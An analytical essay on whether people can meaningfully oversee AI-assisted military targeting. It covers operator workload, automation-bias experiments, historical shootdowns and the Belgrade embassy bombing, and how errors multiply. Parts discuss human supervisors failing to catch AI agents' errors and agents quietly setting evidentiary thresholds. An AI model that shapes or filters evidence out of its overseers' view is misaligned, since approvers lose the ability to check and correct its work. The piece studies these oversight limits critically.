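An operator with ten such drones is busy every minute, however, which is the full-load case in the queueing model. Keeping the operator busy no more than 70 per cent of the time would mean assigning seven drones. In a simulation, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010, *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*) also found signs that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

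The two times in the formula are also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure neglect time by giving a simulated robot a goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The results were too high because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw the robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get round an obstacle. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, since the user has to work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing. Using an interaction time measured with one robot will therefore overestimate how many robots an operator can supervise.

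### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting to the formula. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention, which they call a loss of situation awareness. If WT is the sum of both waits,

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the example above, two minutes of waiting per cycle would reduce the fan-out from ten drones to 9/3 + 1 = 4. Interaction time already includes the time a drone waits while the operator works on that drone's problem.

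In the experiment that measured the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were officers or trainee officers. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes to the plan and one with 13. The software had four versions, and three people used each. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

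Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, in which the operator mainly handled exceptions. Across the experiment, waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds for queues.

Unnoticed problems account for most of the waiting time because they last until the operator happens to look. A queued drone gets help as soon as the operator finishes the previous task, but a forgotten one may keep circling over a target with its weapon unarmed. Automation shortens the queue by shortening the tasks, but it does not make the operator look at the right drone. It can even draw attention away. People who used the version with warnings kept trying to perfect the schedule, and some flew drones through threats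 shown on the neighbouring map.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, also records eight strikes on targets that headquarters had cancelled, although a red message and a sound had announced each cancellation. Seven of the eight came in the busier session, and the effect of tempo was statistically significant. The report's summary links these errors to the most automated software, but the differences between versions were not significant, and with three people per version only a very large difference would have been.

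With so few participants, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The capacities are also predictions from the formula, since nobody supervised more or fewer than four drones. The distinction between the two waits does apply to a targeting staff. More reviewers will shorten a queue, but they may not shorten the wait for a case that everyone believes somebody else is watching.

### One commander and a hundred robots

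Field experiments seem to contradict these small numbers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams sent swarms of small ground and air robots through mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" based on the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

One commander at a time ran the swarm from a virtual-reality headset. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts the algorithm produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, about 3 per cent, were above the threshold for overload. The share rose to 16 per cent during the busiest period, 35 minutes in which the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible in front of visitors.

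The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. In the visitors' shift, the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after the team added simulated ones. On another day, more than 100 simulated vehicles were at work at once. The largest physical deployment had two commanders, who divided the town between them. Both had helped develop the system and practised with it every week, so a newly trained soldier might find the job harder.

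One person could manage so many vehicles because the job rarely required dealing with them individually. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started its phases. The commander could also give the swarm an order such as "survey this building", and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. Each vehicle then planned its own route, and aircraft could swap places when a battery ran low.

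When this broke down, the workload rose sharply. One commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them individually. Both commanders said this added to their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". The longest overload of the exercise lasted over four minutes and came while the network kept failing and the team was restarting with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander's workload therefore depended more on how many vehicles needed individual attention than on how many there were.

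The robots also did not have to recognise difficult targets. DARPA used printed tags to represent civilians, enemies and explosives, and each vehicle read the tags with a camera and looked up their meanings in a table. Adams and colleagues write that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and raise the commander's workload. They measured the commander's effort, but had to estimate the visual part from a model because the headset had no eye tracker. They did not test whether a commander could tell a civilian from a fighter.

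### Recent tests of one-to-many control

Armed forces and companies have since moved towards similar arrangements with fewer vehicles. In January 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) described a demonstration video in which ten quadcopters sent footage to operators on the ground. A year later, on a Florida range, one operator used Auterion's software to hit three targets simultaneously with three armed drones, according to *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (Inside Unmanned Systems). The company said the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and guidance (*Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, Defence Industry Europe).

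In trials in England in June 2026, soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States programmed drone swarms that were "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). The British Army's *Strength in swarms* says of the trials that people must remain responsible for what happens. By November 2026, soldiers in Ukraine had begun to control groups of drones to carry supplies at the front. According to Texty.org.ua's *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), they doubled the number of loads delivered within a month.

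The Ukrainian case is good evidence that one person can get more done with several drones, but it involves no decision to kill anyone. The Florida test did involve force, though three targets on a test range put little strain on anyone's judgment. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, argues that one-to-many control gets round "the limiting factor of human attention", which is largely right for steering.

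### Steering many vehicles and judging many targets

One operator can steer many drones because a single order can go to the whole group. Telling 50 drones to search a valley takes about as long as telling five. But if they find 50 trucks, a reviewer has to look at each one to know whether it is a launcher. In the fan-out formula, each target generally needs a separate interaction, even when software lets one interaction direct a whole group of vehicles.

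Neglect is also harder to notice in target review, and its consequences can be worse. A drone stuck behind a building stops moving, and the display can show that. A truck with the wrong label looks like any other nomination, so the reviewer has no sign that it needs more time. An operator who is slow to notice a stuck drone usually loses some minutes. If a weapon fires unless somebody vetoes it, as in the most automated version of the four-drone experiment, the same lapse in attention can lead to a strike that cannot be undone.

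Better steering can increase the reviewers' workload, because more vehicles find more targets. Suppose one commander keeps 100 drones searching and each nominates an object every ten minutes. That makes 600 nominations an hour. A commander who also had to approve them would have six seconds for each and no time left to steer the swarm. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 50 people in addition to the commander.

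One decision can sometimes cover many targets. If a drone has followed a column of 20 tanks since they left their barracks, an approver may reasonably treat the column as a single case, because somebody has checked that the tanks share the facts that matter. Somebody still has to look at every vehicle, since the approver needs to know if a bus has joined the column on the road. An approver cannot reasonably treat 20 separate vehicles that a program has labelled "tank" as a single case, because they share only the label.

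## How well people catch a machine's mistakes under time pressure

When a machine labels a bus a "tank", human review protects the people inside only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Psychologists have studied how well people catch such mistakes since airliners first carried automated aids. They call the main danger automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, more than the machine's accuracy warrants.

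Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a fuel tanker because the software drew a yellow box around it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An analyst may skip a corner of an image because it contains no box, and miss the launcher parked there. Errors of omission can also kill civilians, for example if staff never check a building because Maven's map does not mark it as protected.

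People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. An analyst who has seen the software mistake ten lorries for launchers may dismiss its eleventh detection even though it is a real launcher. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. A staff can therefore underuse good software overall and still let some of its errors through.

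### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested how people's decisions change as a machine becomes more accurate. Online volunteers searched cloudy grey images for a letter T among shapes like a lopsided L. Each person saw 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. A simulated detection program drew a blue box around anything it classified as a T, much as Maven draws yellow boxes around possible targets. The experimenters warned people that the boxes might be wrong. They divided 208 people into six groups and varied the program's accuracy between groups, from 50 to 95 per cent of images.

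People with more accurate programs got more images right overall but were worse at checking the boxes. A person could spot a false box just by looking at the letter inside it. Almost everyone did so when the program was right half the time, but significantly fewer did when it was right 95 per cent of the time. The size of the drop is uncertain because each person in the 95 per cent group saw only two images with a box around an L and no T to find. A follow-up experiment with programs that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate showed the same downward trend, but it was not statistically significant.

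People were worse at finding targets that the program had missed. A separate group of 37 people working without boxes found about 74 per cent of the Ts. People with boxes found a smaller share of the Ts that the program had left unmarked, even though the experimenters had recruited more reliable volunteers for the group with boxes. In targeting, a launcher the software misses may therefore have a better chance of escaping than if an analyst had searched the image unaided, though often no analyst would have had time to search it.

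People who use a program that repeatedly makes the same mistake may also learn to make it themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 students to sort 60 simulated tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. About half the students saw advice that was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells. On those ten, students with advice made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a further experiment, people who had worked with the advice kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. If the same happens in a headquarters, replacing a faulty model will not immediately end its mistakes, because the analysts will have learned them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people adopt less of a machine's bias when they are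 warned.

### Deciding whether to fire

Two experiments have tested how people respond to advice about whom to attack. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants acted as drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right.

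In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3 per cent of the time and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. When the robot agreed, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

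These people's deference to the robot was understandable. They had seen the image for a fraction of a second, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They could not discover that its advice was worthless, because nobody told them how their earlier decisions had turned out. Officers who approve strikes can be in a similar position when damage assessments come late or are inconclusive. Holbrook and colleagues stress, however, that their task does not resemble real military procedure. They also gave people unlimited time to decide, so the difficulty came from the brief images and not from a deadline.

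Future officers followed wrong advice much less often than other young people in a study with a real time limit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst and could switch answers. The experimenters described the program or analyst as either well tested or still in testing. About half the recommendations were wrong. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

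| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched answers, all rounds | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was "well tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

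The cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. The paper's summary statistics put both switching rates higher, at 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the ratio is similar. The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person mattered little to either group.

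The last two rows of the table measure the same behaviour against different totals. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent exclude those rounds and adjust for differences between the groups, so they better show how often a wrong recommendation changed someone's answer.

The paper also reports algorithm aversion of about 45 per cent in both groups. This figure counts everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, apparently including people who were already right, so it doesn't measure how often people rejected a useful correction. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

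The researchers suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education and training with AI. That is plausible, but the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public, who were close to guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the cadets had also chosen a military career, came from a single academy and did the task three years after the public, when AI tools were far more common. To show that training made the difference, researchers would have to train some cadets and not others.

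### What a countdown does to experts

Everyone in the aircraft study worked under time pressure, so it cannot show what effect that pressure had. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the same people with and without a deadline in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone and, two weeks later, assessed the same images with an AI program's estimate on the screen. Each time, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

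The program reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert working alone was on the correct side of 25 per cent tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, but moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure seems to have made these mistakes larger but no more frequent. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

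With only 19 cases on each side, the comparison is weak, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. Some of the 38 cases may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who judges the same image by eye twice, two weeks apart, might cross the threshold without any advice. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the program under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

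The program reduced the average error, but it corrected 29 wrong judgments about the threshold and made 38 right ones wrong. This matters for targeting, where many decisions depend on whether a case falls above or below a threshold. A program that improves the average estimate of how many people are in a house could still push some estimates below the number at which a strike needs higher approval.

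Other research on time pressure is inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. They also point out that a countdown doesn't fully reproduce working conditions, because the pressure on pathologists usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A targeting staff with a queue faces the same kind of pressure.

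### Can training solve the problem?

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. In the pathology study, more experienced staff relied less on the program. Knowing how accurate a machine is seems to help too. When Matzen's program was right only half the time, people who judged its accuracy correctly gave the right answer on 85 per cent of the images it got wrong, compared with 67 per cent for those who overrated it. Armed forces can train staff on a system's weaknesses if they have measured them.

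Experiments in medicine are less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for medical staff, describes one in which people read mammograms with a program set to give wrong advice some of the time. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced ones, and even very experienced readers reached only 45.5 per cent. In another experiment in the review, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after the experimenters told them the system was unreliable.

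Reviewers may not know when they have checked badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. If people who approve targeting decisions are similarly confident regardless of how well they check, asking them which decisions they feel unsure about will not reliably identify the bad ones.

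Training and experience probably reduce automation bias, then, but they do not remove it. How much would remain in a busy headquarters is uncertain, because the experiments differ from that setting in several ways:

| Study | People | Decisions with advice, per person | How often the advice was wrong | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 | 12 | About half | None on the decision |
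| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 public | Up to 10 | About half | 7 or 10 seconds |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | 20 | Large errors on about half the images | 10 seconds on half the images |
| Vicente and Matute, first experiment | 85 with advice, 84 without | 60 | One in six | None reported |
| Matzen and colleagues, second experiment | 208 | 120 | From one in two to one in 20 | None, but asked to be quick |

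None of these studies tested people after hours of work or at high volume, and participants handled one case at a time with no others waiting. The longest task had 120 images, which would take ten minutes at five seconds each. The limits of 7 and 10 seconds are of the same order as the shortest approval times reported from Gaza, which are disputed, but each cadet made only ten such decisions.

The errors were also much more common than they should be in a system fit for use. If 20 reviewers face 1,000 decisions an hour, each can spend 72 seconds on a nomination. If the software is 99 per cent accurate, each reviewer will see a wrong nomination about once every two hours. Of the studies in the table, only Matzen's comes close to testing errors that rare, and it suggests that people check less carefully as errors become rarer.

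*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that a high volume of approval requests will make matters worse by wearing reviewers down until they approve by reflex, which it calls oversight saturation. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits what the officer told Manson about how rapidly he accepted Maven's labels.

### From catch rates to wrong approvals

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets and 90 per cent of them are correct. Of the 100 wrong ones, reviewers catch 60 per cent, so they stop 60 and approve 40. If they also approve all 900 correct nominations, about one approved strike in 23 is against the wrong target. In general,

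wrong approvals = N × p × (1 − d)

where N is the number of nominations, p is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with the review of AI output in general, uses the same formula. For 1,000 nominations it gives the following numbers of wrong approvals:

| Nominations that are correct | Reviewers catch 30% of wrong ones | Catch 60% | Catch 90% |
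|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 140 | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| 95% | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| 99% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Better software and better review both help, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the software improves. Raising the software's accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent would halve the wrong approvals if reviewers still caught 60 per cent of the errors. If they relaxed and caught only 20 per cent, there would still be 40 wrong approvals. Nothing in Matzen's results suggests a drop that steep, and participants did better overall with better programs. More accurate software should therefore usually reduce wrong approvals, though by less than the accuracy figures alone would suggest.

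Throughput matters at least as much. Suppose a headquarters goes from 1,000 nominations a day to 5,000, with 90 per cent of them still correct and reviewers still catching 60 per cent of the errors. Wrong approvals rise from 40 a day to 200. If reviewers also have less time for each case and catch only 40 per cent of errors, wrong approvals reach 300 a day. More than seven times as many people or places are then attacked by mistake as at the start, although the share of strikes that are wrong has risen by less than half.

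The headquarters records only the errors that reviewers catch, so a commander could easily mistake a fall in the catch rate for an improvement in the software. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that tired reviewers catch 30 per cent of them instead of 60. Recorded errors fall from 60 to 30, while wrong approvals rise from 40 to 70. To find the true catch rate, somebody has to know independently which nominations are wrong, for instance by planting false ones.

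The catch rate also does not count the correct nominations that reviewers reject. Reviewers could catch every error by refusing every strike. If they reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct nominations, 45 real targets are not struck, and some of those may be launchers about to fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews have supervised machines under time pressure for decades, because an incoming missile may leave them only a minute or two. Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, tracks and classifies flying objects and can engage them with little human help. A psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s describes its semi-automatic and automatic modes in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS.

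During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. They also fired on two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, describes what happened. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing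 both men in the Tornado.

The crew made an error of commission by acting on a wrong label. Their training had encouraged this by teaching them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

But the crew also had little to check the label against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals that might have shown the Tornado to be friendly. The other failed because of a fault in the aircraft that the Tornado's crew did not know about. Patriot's classification rules were also too broad, because they covered anti-radiation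 missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A more sceptical Patriot crew might have held fire, but the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot.

The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units rarely faced a real enemy. Allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, about 4,000 for every missile engagement. With around 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of occasions on which a unit could observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shootdown. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on only two of the 41,000 sorties, but those two made up nearly a fifth of its eleven engagements because real targets were rare, as in the example of launchers among 10,000 lorries.

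The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control, but it accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack would require the automatic design. A crew that waits for the system to change a target's label may avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft, but during a heavy attack the same delay could let a missile destroy its battery.

### The Vincennes, 1988

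On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate data from the ship's computers and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In a review that opens the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, concluded that the captain had acted reasonably. That judgment deserves some caution because he was reviewing his own service's conduct, but he was frank about the crew's errors.

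The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. The captain had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the possible threat. A crew member queried the aircraft's identification signal and received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters were using, so he announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. He had set the query to the distance of the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, so it may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the label.

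As the aircraft came within 15 nautical miles, another crew member reported that it was losing height, as an attacker might. It had actually climbed, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three others supported his report, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The chairman doubted that the error had determined that decision, since the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

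The investigation into the Vincennes found that the ship's sensor data were accurate. The crew misread them in the middle of a gunfight, and may then have taken one another's reports as confirmation. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The investigation contradicts them. The chairman noted that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained "a matter for human judgment", so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

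The chairman recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that it separate the most important information from the rest so that officers would not have to look back and forth between screens. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changes the understanding of the situation just as the captain is about to fire. On the Vincennes, that officer would have had 20 to 30 seconds to do so.

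## What the approver cannot see, and how one error reaches many strikes

The data on the Vincennes's screens were accurate, so another minute might have let the crew read them again and notice their mistake. Extra time helps much less when the mistake is already in the file the approver reads. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Staff had been working on the target since mid-April, so they had weeks to find the error.

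The CIA had proposed the target, and its director, George Tenet, explained the mistake to Congress that July. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav supply agency that supported the military. An intelligence officer had its street address but no coordinates, and none of the three maps consulted showed the building. The officer estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives approximate locations, and chose a building about 300 metres from the right one. The nomination went through three CIA meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the location. The error "took on the mantle of fact", Tenet said, and reviewers at two military headquarters assumed the location was accurate.

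An approver with another hour could have read the file twice and found nothing wrong with it. Stopping the strike required someone to ask how the CIA had located the building.

### Judgments made before approval

Targeting software adds more of these early judgments. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates them with a fictional case in which an army is watching a disused community centre and tracks every phone that comes near it. One phone sends a text that a program translates as "launching soon". Another program gives the phone's owner a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his calls, social media and movements, and the army treats anyone who scores seven or more as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score.

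Airwars wrote the story as a criticism of such systems and packed many failures into it, so it illustrates those failures but doesn't show how often they occur. It does show how much people and programs determine before approval. Somebody chose the area to watch, the translation program, the cut-off and the records that count towards the score. With a cut-off of eight, the man would not have counted as a fighter. His file also can't show how many people who score seven are civilians, because that requires information about everyone the program has scored.

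The approver doesn't see what the software left out, either. Suppose a patrol reports that the truck in the clearing carries water, but the software gives the report little weight because it is two hours old. If the summary omits the report, the approver won't learn of it no matter how long they study the summary. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) call such an arrangement a "choice architecture". They argue that a smooth interface makes it hard to ask where data came from, and that the delays it removes gave people a chance to doubt.

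Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* objects that analysts still verify intelligence and lawyers still review strikes. That may well be true, but the embassy nomination also went through several reviews, and each added little to the one before because they all relied on the same unexamined step.

### When an AI agent does the analysis

Davidovic believes AI agents will make this problem much worse. She means systems that combine a language model with tools and memory. They plan a task, carry out a step, check the result and repeat until they judge the task complete.

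Suppose a commander tells such an agent to find the launcher. The agent reconciles conflicting sensor reports. It has a record that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time, so it accepts a weaker match. It also decides whether to refer the remaining uncertainty to a person. Each decision may be sensible, but together they determine how much evidence is enough, which used to be an analyst's job.

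Davidovic's test is whether human judgment helps explain why a target was struck. She compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the charge. She concludes that a human signature is "window-dressing" when agents have chosen and interpreted the evidence.

She considers two ways people might still be in control. The first is designing and testing the agent beforehand, but she argues that it revises its plans and memory so much that their intentions cannot explain a particular result. The second is monitoring the agent, but she thinks it makes too many decisions for anyone to follow without another agent, which would also have to interpret some of what it reports.

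Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, is built around such agents, but armed forces plan to use them. She quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In June, Tucker reported on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, would have agents integrate "information and reasoning" while people keep control of the "highest-impact decisions". Davidovic thinks this division of labour is not enough.

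### Are human analysts any easier to see through?

Commanders have always depended on summaries by people whose reasoning they could not see. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, argues that people often cannot see their own reasoning either. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but none of them mentioned the words when explaining their choice. She also describes an exchange before American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. An airman asked whether the people outside might be civilians, and was told that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. That answer assumed what the airman was questioning. Kovite suggests that software able to explain itself might be easier to correct than people.

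This reply exposes a weakness in Davidovic's analogy, because the police officer who hides the alibi is human. The analogy shows that whoever filters the evidence largely determines the outcome, but not that a machine filters it worse. An agent could inform an approver at least as well as an analyst could. But with an agent, perhaps no person made the judgments between the raw evidence and what the approver sees. That matters a great deal to people who want someone to answer for the strike, and much less to those who only want fewer errors.

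Kovite's evidence shows that people are poor at reporting why a thought occurred to them, but a commander usually needs to know something simpler, such as which maps the analyst used. The officer in the embassy case could presumably have answered that. An agent can also record its sources, probably more completely than a person could remember them. That record would be more useful than the agent's own account of its reasons, which may not match what it did.

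Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations help much in combat. He compares an AI system to a military dog, whose handler cannot read its mind but knows from long experience when it will misbehave. On this view, explanations mainly help designers and fault investigators, while users need familiarity with the system. However, Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study which found that explanations led people to evaluate military AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

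Familiarity also requires a system that stays the same and a user who sees how its advice turns out. The Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven within months, so users had to become familiar with a new one. Approvers may also wait a long time to learn whether a nomination was right, or never find out.

### Twenty errors or a thousand

An analyst who uses a bad method spoils only their own cases, but a fault in shared software or data can spoil cases across a whole headquarters, even if the average error rate is no higher.

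If a headquarters handles cases in batches of 1,000, and each case independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a batch will contain 20 errors on average. Only about 1 per cent of batches will contain more than 30, and almost none will contain more than 40. If instead each batch has a 2 per cent chance of a single fault that makes every case wrong, the average is still 20, but 98 per cent of batches will have no errors and the other 2 per cent will have 1,000 each.

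Most real situations fall between these extremes. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between errors in any two cases, the standard deviation of the number of errors, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )

where N is the number of cases and p is the chance that any one is wrong. For 1,000 cases and a 2 per cent error rate, this gives about 4 when errors are independent and 140 when they are all shared. A correlation of only 0.05 already gives 32.

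Shared faults are also easy to miss in testing. An evaluator who tested ten all-or-nothing batches would see no errors 82 per cent of the time.

### What the cases have in common

Cases can share a map, a database, a recognition model or a cut-off, so one error can reach many strikes. In the embassy case, every database that listed the embassy still had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Staff checked for protected buildings near the target and found none. Other reviewers compared the target's coordinates with a database entry, but an analyst had entered those same coordinates, so the check was circular. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue "targets not non-targets". Some American officials knew that the embassy had moved, and a 1997 report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Newer tools can have the same gap.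 An analyst's 2019 note about a school in Minab, Iran, was in a program with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The wrong address led to one bombing in a campaign that attacked just over 900 targets in 78 days, according to Hamre (1999), then the deputy defence secretary. In 2026 American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours (Washington Institute, *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*). At that pace, a headquarters could act on a fault in its data hundreds of times before the first damage assessments exposed it.

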